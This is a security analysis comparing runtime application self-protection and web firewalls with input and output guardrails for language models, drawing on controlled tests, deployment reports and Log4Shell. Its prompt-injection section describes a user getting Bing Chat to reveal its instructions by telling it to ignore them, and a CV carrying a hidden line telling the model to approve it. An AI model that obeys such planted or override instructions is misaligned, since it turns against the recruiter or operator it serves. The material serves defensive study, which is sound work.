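# Narrow coverage in runtime defences: what the record of RASP suggests for input and output guardrails on language models

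## What runtime self-protection and language-model guardrails do

Runtime application self-protection (RASP) is security software that runs inside another program, monitors what that program does and blocks operations it classifies as attacks. In applications of large language models, a guardrail is a filter, separate from the main model, that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or both and can block them. Both are meant to stop an exploit as it happens, without repairing the underlying flaw, so their value depends heavily on which attacks they catch.

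The technology research firm Gartner named RASP in 2012, and Infosecurity Magazine's *The Growth of Runtime Application Self Protection* credits its analyst Joseph Feiman with the term. In a report of 24 April that year, quoted by the vendor Contrast Security, Gartner explained that the products companies then used to protect running applications inspected network traffic but "cannot see how that traffic is being processed within applications". They therefore often lacked the accuracy to justify cutting off a user's session, and companies used them only for alerts and logs. Gartner's glossary entry *Runtime application self-protection (RASP)*, by contrast, defines RASP as part of the application or its runtime environment, able to control execution as well as detect attacks. Operators can choose between two modes, which Feiman described in Computer Weekly's *RASP helps apps protect themselves,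 but is it ready for the enterprise?* as a diagnostic mode that only sounds an alarm and a self-protection mode that stops the malicious execution.

### One request through a web application

In an injection, data from an outsider runs as part of a command or query. The textbook case is SQL injection, named after the language most databases use. For example, a clinic's staff might look up patients by surname on an internal website, where the application pastes whatever the user types into an SQL query for records with that surname. This works for an ordinary surname. But if someone types a quotation mark and then a condition that is always true, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the surname and the rest as part of the command, and returns every patient's record.

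A RASP product for Java starts work before any request arrives. Java programs run as bytecode, an intermediate form that the Java virtual machine executes, and the virtual machine accepts add-ons called agents. *Package java.lang.instrument*, the documentation for Java's instrumentation facility, describes how agents can transform a program's classes as they load. Oracle's *JDK for Solaris Developer's Guide* explains that they do this by modifying the methods' bytecode, so the clinic's programmers don't have to change their source code. Aliyun's *OpenRASP浅析*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the free RASP product that Baidu released in 2017, describes how the agent uses this rewriting at server start to place hooks on the functions that query the database, read and write files, and run system commands. Such functions are called sinks, the points where a program does something consequential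 with data.

When the search request arrives, the agent can inspect it. Some designs also mark all outside data as untrusted and track the mark through the program. *Systematic Approach for Web Protection Runtime Tools’ Effectiveness Analysis* (Sureda Riera, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues, 2022) lists this technique, called taint analysis, among those that RASP products use. The application then builds its query and calls the database function. The hook runs before that function does, so the agent has the finished query exactly as the database would receive it.

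Lane (2019), in *Understanding and Selecting RASP 2019*, describes one way to judge a query. The agent breaks the query into tokens, the words and symbols of SQL, and compares the result with the structure that the programmer intended. A surname takes up one token however long it is. An injected always-true condition adds several, so the clause holds two comparisons instead of one, and the agent detects that the query has been altered. It throws an error inside the application before the query runs, and the application then has to recover gracefully. MITRE's *Database Query String Analysis* mentions other tests at the same point, which look for administrative commands or for commands that are unusual for a given user's role. The structural test is the cleanest of these, because SQL has a fixed grammar and a surname should not change the structure of a query.

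An agent, however, can only check where it has a hook and a rule. Lane warns that full visibility requires monitoring every relevant interface, which reduces speed. The arrangement has changed little since. A manual that Huawei Cloud updated in October 2025 describes probes at an application's key functions and lists a detection rule for each type of attack. Protection therefore depends a good deal on which attacks vendors choose to write rules for. Saha and Sanyal (2014), in *Application Layer Intrusion Detection with Combination of Explicit-Rule-Based and Machine Learning Algorithms*, observed that the commercial products of the time dealt mostly with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it.

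A clerk at the clinic might instead open a record that they have no right to see. If the application doesn't check permissions, the query that reaches the sink is well formed, and its structure shows no sign of misuse. RASP could in principle catch this through what Lane calls "checkpointing", where the agent treats a request as hostile if it passes one point in the program but bypasses another that it should have passed. But checkpointing requires knowledge of how the particular application should behave, which a rule about SQL grammar does not.

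The RASP label also covers products that work quite differently. Lane includes plugins that match each incoming request against known attack signatures, replacements for the whole Java virtual machine, and a hybrid that first scans the source code to build a list of permitted behaviour. Lane describes the signature-matching plugins as effectively web application firewalls with some extra analysis.

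### The same request at a firewall

A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter in front of an application, usually in a separate process that relays traffic to it. At the clinic, the WAF receives the search text, including the quotation mark, and compares it with signatures of known attacks. The surname O'Brien also contains a quotation mark, so the mark alone does not indicate an attack. The WAF never receives the query that the application builds. If the clinic's programmers used parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that data can never be run as a command, the attack text is harmless, but the WAF cannot detect that. OpenRASP's documentation advertises this difference between RASP and a WAF, promising that only successful attacks trigger OpenRASP's alarms.

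Descriptions of WAFs differ on whether they inspect responses as well as requests. *Comparing Effectiveness and Efficiency of Interactive Application Security Testing (IAST)* (Seth, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) describes a WAF as monitoring requests only. Sureda Riera and colleagues describe it as intercepting responses too, and one of the firewalls they cover, ModSecurity, holds the full text of both before passing them on. The broader description is therefore better, at least for products of that kind. Such a WAF could in principle detect an outgoing page with thousands of patient records, but not why the application produced it.

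Working outside the application has two further drawbacks. A WAF may parse text differently from the application, and attackers exploit the differences. Sureda Riera and colleagues list changes of letter case, inserted comments and synonyms for SQL functions among the known evasions. Saha and Sanyal add that a WAF typically lacks the details of a user's session, including the user's level of privilege, so it has trouble stopping someone from acting above that level. But a WAF works with applications in any programming language, while vendors have to build RASP separately for each.

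### One prompt through a language-model application

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. The application sends its instructions and the candidate's CV to the model as a single prompt.

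With guardrails in place, an input filter first checks the whole prompt or only the CV, depending on how the developer has set it up. The filter returns a verdict, or a score that the application compares with a threshold. If the text passes, the main model writes its assessment. An output filter then checks the assessment before the recruiter sees it, and the application can withhold it or replace it with a refusal. Some applications also let the model use tools, for instance to email an interview invitation. In those applications, the model's output can trigger actions before the final reply, and a filter that checks only that reply runs too late to stop them.

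The filters are mostly of three kinds. Pattern rules search for listed phrases or formats. They take little compute and are predictable, but David C is wary of them because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways that a list of known bad phrases would miss. Small classifiers are trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. They can catch rewordings that no list contains, but what they catch depends on those examples, and they are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives later. The third kind uses a general language model to judge the text against a written policy. An operator can change this filter by editing the policy, but each check requires another model call, and attackers can try to sway the judging model through the text it has to read.

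These guardrails are all positioned more like a WAF than like RASP, because they receive the main model's input and output text but have no access to the processing in between. The nearest equivalent to a sink is a tool call, where the application can inspect a specific action before it happens.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions. An injection is direct when the attacker types the text. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions by telling it to ignore them. An injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as when a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the CV. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce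 content its provider forbids, such as directions for making a weapon.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" are used loosely. IBM counts making a chatbot say things it shouldn't as a basic form of prompt injection, which would include most jailbreaks. The distinction is useful because the two attacks wrong different people and leave different evidence. Prompt injection turns an application against its owner or user, as when the recruiter wanted an honest score and got the one the candidate wanted. In a jailbreak, the model breaks the provider's rule to give the user what they asked for.

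A filter would find no harmful content in "Approve this CV for interview", which the recruiter might type on any working day. The problem is where the instruction came from, and a filter that receives all the text as one undivided block has little information about that. A successful jailbreak, by contrast, has to produce forbidden content, however innocent the request looks, so an output filter can look for that content unless it is disguised too.

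David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, though the name invites the comparison. Parameterised queries fix the underlying cause of SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without separating the two, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can always manipulate into misusing its privileges, and limit what it is able to do. If that is right, SQL injection, the attack RASP handles best, has little in common with prompt injection, the attack guardrails most need to handle.

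### What counts as coverage

RASP is usually assessed against the 2021 edition of the Top Ten, a list of the most critical risks to web applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the list and has since revised it in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025).

| 2021 rank | Category in 2021 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
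| 1 | Broken access control | 1 |
| 2 | Cryptographic failures | 4 |
| 3 | Injection | 5 |
| 4 | Insecure design | 6 |
| 5 | Security misconfiguration | 2 |
| 6 | Vulnerable and outdated components | 3, widened to software supply chain failures |
| 7 | Identification and authentication failures | 7, renamed |
| 8 | Software and data integrity failures | 8 |
| 9 | Security logging and monitoring failures | 9, renamed |
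| 10 | Server-side request forgery (making a server send requests for the attacker) | Part of 1 |
| – | – | 10, mishandling of exceptional conditions (new) |

OWASP's injection category is broad. Cross-site scripting joined it in 2021, as The Record's *OWASP Top 10 ranking has a new leader after ten years* reported, and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2021 Category A03:2021* also lists SQL injection, system-command injection and the inclusion of remote files. The 2025 edition keeps all four. Sureda Riera and colleagues compare WAFs and RASP on six types of attack. Four fall within OWASP's injection category, and two, path traversal and open redirects, do not. A tool that stops only injection would therefore cover one of OWASP's ten categories but four of the six attack types in that comparison.

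OWASP prefers root causes to symptoms, so several of the other nine categories name faults in how people design or run software, such as logging failures, rather than kinds of attack. Even a perfect runtime defence would not cover all ten categories, which is a reason to be careful with any count of categories covered.

Class coverage, meaning which types of attack a defence detects at all, is only one thing that people mean by coverage. Another is the share that it catches within a type. Testers sort results into true positives (TP, attacks flagged), false negatives (FN, attacks missed), false positives (FP, harmless inputs flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless inputs passed), and compute:

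- detection rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision, the share of alarms that are real = TP / (TP + FP)

Sureda Riera and colleagues rank tools by the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). None of these figures means much alone. A filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. If a site receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, a precision below 1%.

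A pooled detection rate can also hide a gap in class coverage. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks in a test are SQL injection, a tool that stops all of those and nothing else scores 90%.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, so a high score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't establish how well a defence will work against one. The attacker may need very little feedback. Sureda Riera and colleagues cite work on attackers who time a server's replies to infer whether a WAF blocked a request, then adjust the next one. This trial and error can also help the defender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack while someone is still refining it.

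Seth and colleagues found that RASP prevented only injection attacks in the medical-records system where they tried it. Are language-model guardrails as narrow against prompt injection and jailbreaks? If so, are they limited in the classes of attack they detect, the share they catch, or how long they keep working once the attacker adapts?

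## Controlled tests of RASP on applications with known flaws

A fair test of a runtime defence needs an application whose flaws are already catalogued. Without a catalogue, a tester can't tell whether a product that raised no alarm missed an attack or had nothing to stop. Cataloguing takes a long time, which is probably the main reason so few people outside the vendors have tested RASP. When Sureda Riera and colleagues looked for earlier comparisons in 2022, they found one from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, between HP's RASP product and an unnamed WAF, but it lacked the metrics for an objective comparison. In another SANS paper, *Runtime Application Self-Protection (RASP), Investigation of the Effectiveness of a RASP Solution*, Fry (2019) argues that because most applications are custom-coded, each organisation has to try RASP on its own applications before relying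 on it. If so, no single test can settle how well RASP works, and the published tests disagree in ways that support Fry's argument.

### One product on a medical-records system

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) catalogued the flaws in OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with 3,985,596 lines of code that clinics and researchers use around the world. The work took four graduate students a combined eleven months full time and twenty months part time, with help from an undergraduate and a large security class.

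The search for flaws used four methods. Testers worked by hand through 131 written test cases that drew on OWASP's published list of security requirements. Students spent three hours each attacking the system however they liked. Dynamic scanners probed the running application automatically, and static scanners searched its source code. The static scanners found 823 flaws and the dynamic ones 23, though a summary table in the December 2023 preprint by Seth and colleagues swaps the two totals.

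Seth and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the catalogue, then ran the same 131 cases with three other tools attached to OpenMRS. Two were commercial products for interactive application security testing, which put an agent inside the application much as RASP does but report weaknesses to a tester instead of blocking attacks. The third was a RASP product, which the researchers don't name. Whenever it blocked an attack, they matched the alert to a flaw found by another technique and counted RASP as having prevented that flaw's exploitation.

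RASP prevented the exploitation of 44 flaws in an average run of the test cases, and all 44 were injection flaws. The table compares that result with the flaws that the same 131 cases exposed when people ran them by hand and when the interactive testing products monitored them. Interactive testing found 91 flaws in total, and nearly half of them fall into more than one category.

| OWASP category (2021) | Found by hand | Found by interactive testing | Prevented by RASP |
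|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Cryptographic failures | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Injection | 5 | 19 | 44 |
| Insecure design | 8 | 26 | 0 |
| Security misconfiguration | 5 | 31 | 0 |
| Vulnerable and outdated components | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identification and authentication failures | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Software and data integrity failures | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Security logging and monitoring failures | 3 | 12 | 0 |
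| Server-side request forgery | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the nine zeros are stronger evidence than others, because a zero is informative only where the test cases contained flaws for RASP to miss. Testers found 13 authentication flaws by hand, all in the more severe of the two groups into which Seth and colleagues sorted flaws. The zeros for insecure design and misconfiguration also rest on a fair number of flaws. The zero for server-side request forgery is weak evidence, because there was only one flaw to miss. For outdated components there were no flaws to miss, because none of the techniques examines the third-party libraries that an application uses, so the study doesn't show whether RASP can stop attacks on an outdated library. A company that wants to find outdated components needs a different kind of tool, which compares its libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities.

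Even the well-founded zeros don't always mean that RASP missed an attack, because some test cases only check whether an application meets a security requirement. For instance, OWASP's list includes a minimum password length. A tester who finds that the system accepts a short password has found an authentication flaw, but hasn't made an attack that a runtime defence could block. The same is true of missing log entries. The published counts don't separate cases like these from real attacks that went through, so the study gives no rate for how often RASP misses attacks outside injection. The distinction hardly matters to a company that hopes to install RASP and leave its flaws unfixed, since the product did nothing about those flaws either way. Seth and colleagues conclude that RASP is no replacement for finding vulnerabilities.

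In the injection row, RASP prevented the exploitation of 44 flaws, while people who ran the 131 cases by hand found 5 and the interactive products found 19. Much of the difference probably comes from how Seth and colleagues counted flaws. They matched RASP's alerts to flaws that any of the techniques had found. The students' free exploration alone had found 119 injection flaws and the static scanners 58, so RASP could get credit for protecting a flaw that the written cases had exercised without exposing it to the tester. Someone testing by hand also has to notice that the application misbehaved, whereas an agent at a sink can detect an altered query even if the resulting page looks normal.

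That second reason doesn't explain the gap between 19 and 44, since the interactive products also worked from inside the application. But on identical cases, one of the two interactive products found 23 flaws of all kinds and the other found 68. With that much variation between tools of the same type, a factor of two between tools of different types is not very surprising. The figure of 44 is good evidence that the RASP product was active at many points in OpenMRS, but poor evidence that RASP detects injection better than a tester does.

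RASP prevented the exploitation of at most 37% (44/119) of the known injection flaws, since the catalogue holds at least the 119 from the students. This is not a detection rate, because the 131 cases may never have attacked most of the other flaws, and the true share of attacks stopped could be far higher. Seth and colleagues also give no false-positive rate for RASP. Their study measures class coverage well, but only for one product on one application.

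The interactive products are the most useful comparison in the study. They found flaws in eight of the ten categories from roughly the same position as the RASP agent, which shows that an agent inside an application can collect evidence about much more than injection. However, when the researchers reviewed the alerts, only about half of one product's and about a third of the other's were genuine. A false alarm during testing takes up some of an analyst's time, but a product that blocked on the same evidence would keep breaking the application for its users. The narrow coverage of RASP may therefore result as much from the certainty that blocking requires as from the limits on what the agent can observe.

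It is hard to say how far the result extends to other products. Seth and colleagues estimate that a statistically sound comparison would need at least 10 to 20 more applications, which they consider impractical given the effort that testing one application took. They also expect that the types of attack RASP prevents could change with the application and the method of attack. They presented the test at a conference in October 2025, but it grew out of Seth's 2022 master's thesis, so the product they tested is probably at least four years old.

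### Four products against six types of attack

Sureda Riera and colleagues tested small web pages instead of a large application, which was less realistic but allowed exact counts. They took 238 vulnerable test cases and 134 safe ones from two public collections written for testing security tools. They first attacked the pages with no defence in place, using ZAP, a free vulnerability scanner. From the results they selected 1,341 payloads, the strings that the scanner submits. Of these, 684 had exploited a vulnerable page and 657 had failed against a safe one. They then repeated the attacks with each of four products switched on: the RASP products Contrast and Fortify Application Defender, and the WAFs ModSecurity and Imperva.

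The table shows how many payloads each product flagged for each of the six attack types. In remote file inclusion, the attacker makes the application load code from another server. In path traversal, the attacker manipulates a file name to make the application access files outside the folder it should stay in. In an open redirect, the attacker uses a trusted site's link to send visitors to another site the attacker has chosen.

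| Type of attack | Payloads | Contrast (RASP) | Fortify (RASP) | ModSecurity (WAF) | Imperva (WAF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 200 | 183 | 200 | 200 | 191 |
| Command injection | 78 | 13 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| Cross-site scripting | 61 | 42 | 59 | 61 | 61 |
| Remote file inclusion | 57 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Path traversal | 196 | 187 | 0 | 113 | 196 |
| Open redirect | 92 | 46 | 62 | 33 | 0 |
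| All attacks | 684 | 487 | 321 | 490 | 500 |
| Harmless payloads flagged | 657 | 0 | 39 | 497 | 498 |

Fortify flagged every SQL injection but no command injections, although a system command is among the most obvious sinks to watch. Contrast flagged some attacks of every type, but its detection rate ranged from 17% for command injection to 95% for path traversal. The claim that "RASP stops injection and nothing else" therefore overstates how well Fortify detected injection and understates the range of attacks Contrast detected. OWASP's 2021 list counts path traversal and open redirects as broken access control, a category in which the product on OpenMRS prevented nothing. So Contrast and Fortify each cover two OWASP categories, injection and broken access control.

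The two studies are compatible if RASP detects hostile input at a sink, whichever category OWASP puts the flaw in. In all six types tested, the attacker submits input that an honest user would have no reason to submit. The test did not include cases where the request itself looks ordinary, such as a clerk opening a record without the right to see it. OWASP's category of broken access control includes both path traversal and the clerk's request, and a product can do well on the first while having no means of recognising the second.

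Fortify's three zeros may also reflect which protections the vendor had switched on by default, rather than what the agent could detect. Sureda Riera and colleagues left the products on their default settings, apart from a few ModSecurity rules that they changed so that the scanner could run. The RASP products let an operator switch protection on or off for each category. A customer who never changes the defaults would get the same result either way.

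The published averages make the gaps hard to see. Sureda Riera and colleagues report an overall recall of 0.706 for Contrast, 0.803 for Fortify, 0.655 for ModSecurity and 0.897 for Imperva, each a weighted average across the six types that leaves out extreme values. For Fortify, this excludes its zero recall on three types and its perfect score on SQL injection, so the 0.803 reflects only cross-site scripting and open redirects. In the raw counts, Fortify flagged 321 of 684 attacks, a recall of 0.47. Imperva's published average also excludes two zeros, and its recall from the raw counts is 0.73. Contrast and ModSecurity have raw recalls of 0.71 and 0.72, so three of the four products caught almost the same share of the attacks.

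The correction changes the F-scores too, though not the order of the four products. In terms of raw counts, the F-score is

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

which for Fortify gives 642 / (642 + 39 + 363) = 0.61, well below the published 0.777. Contrast still leads with 0.83. Imperva and ModSecurity both score 0.59, so Fortify is barely ahead of the firewalls. The paper's general conclusion that RASP products outscored WAFs therefore depends mostly on Contrast.

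The products differ far more in precision. Contrast flagged no harmless payloads, for a precision of 1, while about half of each firewall's alarms were false. Both firewalls flagged roughly 76% of the harmless payloads, slightly more than the share of attacks they flagged. A filter that blocked three-quarters of all requests at random would have done about as well, so the high recall that the paper reports for Imperva is weak evidence that it can recognise an attack. Among the RASP products, Fortify was less precise than Contrast. All 39 of its false alarms came from cross-site scripting, where it flagged nearly two-thirds of the harmless payloads.

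However, all 1,341 payloads came from an attack scanner, and the "harmless" ones were attempts that the page withstood. The test counts a false positive when a WAF blocks such an attempt, even though many site owners would want it blocked. The test shows that Contrast could tell attacks that would work from attacks that wouldn't, which is the advantage that vendors claim for running inside the application. It doesn't show how often either kind of product blocks legitimate input, such as a customer's surname with an apostrophe.

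The attacks also came from one scanner, which ran the same script whatever the defence did. Sureda Riera and colleagues expected the firewalls to improve once configured for the application, and wanted later tests to include newer attacks, such as those on the Log4j logging library that emerged in late 2021.

### Deserialization attacks and attackers who adapt

*JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested tuned products on real applications and against attackers who could change their approach. It studied unsafe deserialization. Many applications convert objects, the structured data a program holds in memory, into text or bytes to store or send them, and rebuild them later. An outsider who can supply this text or these bytes can choose which kinds of object the application builds and what they contain. Rebuilding them can trigger a chain of the application's own methods that ends,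 for example, in a system command.

OWASP's 2021 list places such flaws under software and data integrity failures. The OpenMRS study provides little evidence on this category, among others, because running the test cases by hand exposed only one flaw.

The researchers set up 16 deployments, each with one publicly known flaw, across six applications. For each flaw, an expert wrote five attacks with different aims, such as running a command, reading a file or changing the application's settings. One served as the starting example, and the other four were held out of tuning. All 64 held-out attacks worked when no defence was present. Datadog's RASP, OpenRASP and ModSecurity each received 12 rounds of tuning on other attacks.

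For comparison, the researchers included Tetragon, a free tool that enforces restrictions at the operating-system level. They gave each service one blanket policy that barred it from starting other programs, writing outside the data folders or making external connections. Their own system, Janus, uses language-model agents to write a separate set of rules for each flaw, spread across the firewall, the application and the operating system.

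| Defence | Held-out attacks that succeeded | Ordinary requests rejected | Functionality tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity (WAF) | 55.0% | 4.5% | 88.3% |
| Datadog RASP | 48.4% | 0.6% | 96.9% |
| OpenRASP | 50.0% | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| Tetragon | 18.8% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| Janus | 6.2% | 0.3% | 98.4% |

RASP stopped about half the attacks, so its coverage extends beyond OWASP's injection category. But neither RASP product stopped all four held-out attacks on any of the 16 deployments. The firewall, ModSecurity, did almost as well on the 15 deployments where it applies; attackers reach the other one without using the web. On those 15, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Datadog's product, 51.7% against OpenRASP and 55.0% against ModSecurity.

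As in 2022, the clearer difference was in false alarms, and this time the harmless requests were legitimate uses of the applications. ModSecurity rejected them more than five times as often as either RASP product, even after tuning. This is better evidence for RASP's precision than the scanner payloads were, although the gap is much smaller than the one Sureda Riera and colleagues measured. RASP also slowed the applications more, adding about 10% to the 95th-percentile response time, compared with 3.2% for ModSecurity.

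The average of one half combines sharply different results for different applications. Five of the flaws were in Jenkins, a server that software teams use to build and test their code, and 17 of 20 attacks on them succeeded against each RASP product. On the four flaws in Apache OFBiz, a business management system, only 4 of 16 did. Yang and colleagues trace the failures to where the products place their hooks. Jenkins uses a library called XStream to rebuild objects from XML. On the Jenkins flaw they describe in most detail, the generic hooks of both products missed this step and stopped none of the four attacks.

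The age of the flaws seems to matter less. All five Jenkins flaws date from 2026, while those in OFBiz date from 2020 and 2021. But each product stopped three of the four attacks on a 2026 flaw in the analytics program Metabase, which would be surprising if the vendors hadn't caught up with recent flaws. Metabase and OFBiz both use Java's built-in format for stored objects, which fits the explanation about hooks better.

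When the RASP products stopped an attack, they mostly did so at the sensitive operation at the end of the chain. An attacker who can reach a different sensitive operation may therefore get past them. The researchers could test this on 12 deployments by switching to a harmful effect that the other attacks hadn't used. The attack success rate rose from 39.6% to 55.6% against Datadog's product and from 41.7% to 59.7% against OpenRASP. It rose even more, from 12.5% to 36.8%, against Tetragon, which also works by denying particular operations.

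Tetragon's blanket restrictions still let through far fewer attacks than RASP did in both conditions. They do not need to detect an attack, because they block the operation for everyone. But some features of these applications legitimately start programs or write files, and Tetragon failed at least one functionality test on 12 of the 16 deployments.

These results call for caution mainly because Yang and colleagues designed the test to evaluate Janus. They chose only deployments where at least one of Janus's controls could act on the attack, and Janus could generate rules for the specific flaw while the RASP products relied on general ones. Its lead over the other defences may well be smaller in an independent test. The comparison between RASP and ModSecurity is less of a concern because the researchers had no stake in either, but it covers only one class of attack in six applications, five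 of them written for the Java platform.

The test also replaced the fixed script with adaptive attackers. Three automated agents, running on the language models GPT6 Luna and Grok 4.7, each had 200 queries and an hour per deployment. They saw the application's responses but had no information about the defence. Across the 48 pairings of agent and deployment for each product, the agents got past Datadog's product in 29 and OpenRASP in 32. No deployment withstood all three agents. When the researchers revealed the defence's policy, the totals rose to 34 and 37. A human expert from the research team, with eight hours per deployment, got past Datadog's product on 12 of the 16 deployments and OpenRASP on 13.

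## Reports from RASP in everyday use

The researchers in those experiments knew every flaw beforehand and could leave the defences fully switched on. A company that runs RASP on live services has neither advantage. Its experience can show how much protection RASP still gives when it shares a machine with customers' traffic, and occasionally what happens when an attack uses a previously unknown flaw. However, few such companies publish detailed accounts.

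### Meituan's deployment

The fullest account is a post by Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. It appeared on the company's engineering blog in January 2024 and later in the collection *2024年美团技术年货*. Meituan wrote its own RASP for Java, which more than 80% of its services use, and has over a million Java service nodes to protect.

An operator can load a Java agent by naming it in the command that starts a program, so that it is in place before any traffic arrives, or by attaching it to a program that is already running. Meituan began with the second method because several hundred thousand machines were already in service, at least three different systems released software to them, and the security team had no authority to restart other teams' programs.

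Attaching the agent disrupted the services. In one example, a Java process's CPU use jumped from about zero to 50% while the agent loaded. In another, the 99.99th-percentile response time rose from 5 milliseconds to 1,000. This happened partly because the virtual machine pauses the application while it rewrites classes. Meituan now rewrites the most frequently called functions at start-up, before any requests arrive, and attaches the rest of the agent later to turn the checks on.

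Once the agent is running, its overhead is much lower. Meituan measured CPU use on an eight-core machine at loads from 20 to 500 requests per second, and the agent added between 0.06 and 3.73 percentage points. The largest increase came at the highest load, where CPU use rose from 52.8% to 56.5%. The machine's maximum throughput fell from 620 requests per second to about 588, a loss of 5%. Average memory use also rose, from 638 to 822 megabytes at 350 requests per second. These figures come from a load test and leave out the disruption while the agent loads.

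Meituan's RASP has rules for command execution, SQL injection, file access, unsafe deserialization, malicious expressions and misuse of JNDI, Java's interface to directory services. This list is broader than the OpenMRS result would suggest, since the product tested there prevented only injection, but it does not show which attacks the rules stop in practice. Meituan reports that its RASP has repeatedly detected huge numbers of attacks, but does not say how many it missed or how many legitimate requests it blocked.

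The post gives more detail about when the checks don't run. If a server runs short of CPU or the checks take too long, the agent switches off the hooks concerned and lets some traffic through unchecked. If the strain gets worse, the agent stops blocking and only reports until the server recovers. A newly loaded agent checks only a small share of requests at first, for instance 1%, because Java runs new code slowly. The agent also doesn't run in programs that it can't identify or that are incompatible with it. Before Meituan's engineers found a way to update the agent in place, a new hook had no effect until the service restarted, and some core data services could go six months or more without a restart.

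Meituan has good reason to put the service first, because a bug in the RASP agent can bring the application down. It treats any RASP failure as an incident that affects core functions and will probably last more than five minutes. When RASP is run this way, a detection rate measured in a laboratory is closer to an upper limit on the rate in everyday use than to an estimate of it, because laboratory tests don't normally include the hours when half the hooks are off.

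### Log4Shell and the final operation

Log4Shell was a flaw, disclosed in December 2021, in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs use. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) explains how it worked. Log4j treated certain expressions in log messages as instructions to look something up, and some of these lookups used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI). An attacker who got a JNDI lookup into a log message could make the application contact a server the attacker chose. The server's reply could refer to Java code stored elsewhere, which the Java virtual machine would then download and load.

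*Low-level RASP* (Li, Li and Lin, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, explains that different defences can observe different parts of this sequence. A WAF can observe only the incoming text, and a monitor on the host machine can observe only the network request that follows. A RASP agent can observe both, as well as the call to the lookup function in between, so it has a much better chance of connecting them.

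According to Contrast Security's *WAF, RASP and Log4Shell*, the company's RASP product had offered protection against this kind of code execution since about 2018, although its engineers had not foreseen the flaw. They had put a barrier between operations that attackers often exploit, such as deserialization, and operations that attackers want to reach, such as starting a process or loading code. The popular Log4Shell exploits had to cross that barrier. The claim is plausible, even from a vendor, because a rule of this kind doesn't need to mention Log4j.

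The same post acknowledges that Contrast's product did not stop attackers from using the lookup to leak secrets from the application without running any code, because the leak was complete before the attack reached the barrier. Contrast Security promised a fix within days. A year later, Contrast Security's *Hardening Log4j defenses with new Contrast Protect JNDI injection rule* announced a rule for JNDI attacks in general. The rule acts before the application loads data from the outside server.

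So a check on the final operation can stop an exploit that nobody has catalogued, but only if the exploit has to pass through an operation the agent watches. Log4Shell met this condition when the attacker wanted to run code, but not when the attacker only wanted a password. The condition also explains the Jenkins result in Yang and colleagues' test, where the generic hooks missed the step that rebuilt the objects. An attack on access control may involve no suspicious operation.

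Independent evidence on RASP and Log4Shell is scarce. The closest is a test of an academic prototype in *SBOM.EXE* (2024), in which researchers reproduced the exploit in a small demonstration application. They first ran tests to record the classes that the application loads in normal use. When they launched the attack, their agent found that the attacker's class was not on the list and shut the application down before the class could run. The agent had no rule about Log4j, so the experiment supports Contrast's explanation of why its own barrier worked.

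This is weaker evidence for RASP products in general, because the researchers picked an exploit whose workings they already knew and used a method stricter than most companies could tolerate. The agent may also shut down the application over a harmless class that the tests did not record.

It is also hard to judge how much RASP helped its customers, because little is known about what happened to organisations without it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected to find serious damage when it investigated the Log4j episode. ReversingLabs' *CISA Log4j threat will linger for years* reported that the board "did not learn of any significant attacks impacting organizations", though the board warned that poor reporting might be the reason. If organisations without RASP mostly reported no serious harm either, the absence of reported breaches among Contrast's customers is weak evidence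 that the product protected them.

### Banking apps on users' phones

Vendors also sell RASP for mobile apps. On a web server, the defender controls the machine and attacks arrive in requests, whereas mobile RASP protects a program from tampering on the user's own device. Promon's *RASP for web apps vs. mobile apps* describes it as also protecting against suspicious code inside the app.

*Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 Android apps from seven countries in East and Southeast Asia against an imitation of FjordPhantom, malware that tricks people into installing what looks like their bank's app. The malware runs the real app inside a virtual environment that the attacker controls and disables the app's check for malicious accessibility services, which can read the screen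 and press buttons on the user's behalf. Because the malware doesn't alter the banking app's own code, a check for altered code finds nothing wrong.

The researchers packaged each app in the same way and counted it as resistant if the normal version ran for 30 seconds and the packaged version crashed. On this measure, 47 of the 83 apps (57%) resisted. The researchers also used a scanner to identify commercial protection. Eight apps had a "protector", a type of RASP that combines scrambled code with defences against tampering and debugging, and six of those eight resisted.

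That 75% is not a detection rate, since an app that crashes may have detected the virtual environment or may just be unable to run there. The sample of eight apps is also very small. If protectors made no difference, eight apps picked at random from the 83 would include at least six resistant ones about a quarter of the time. Two apps also resisted even though the scanner found no protection in them.

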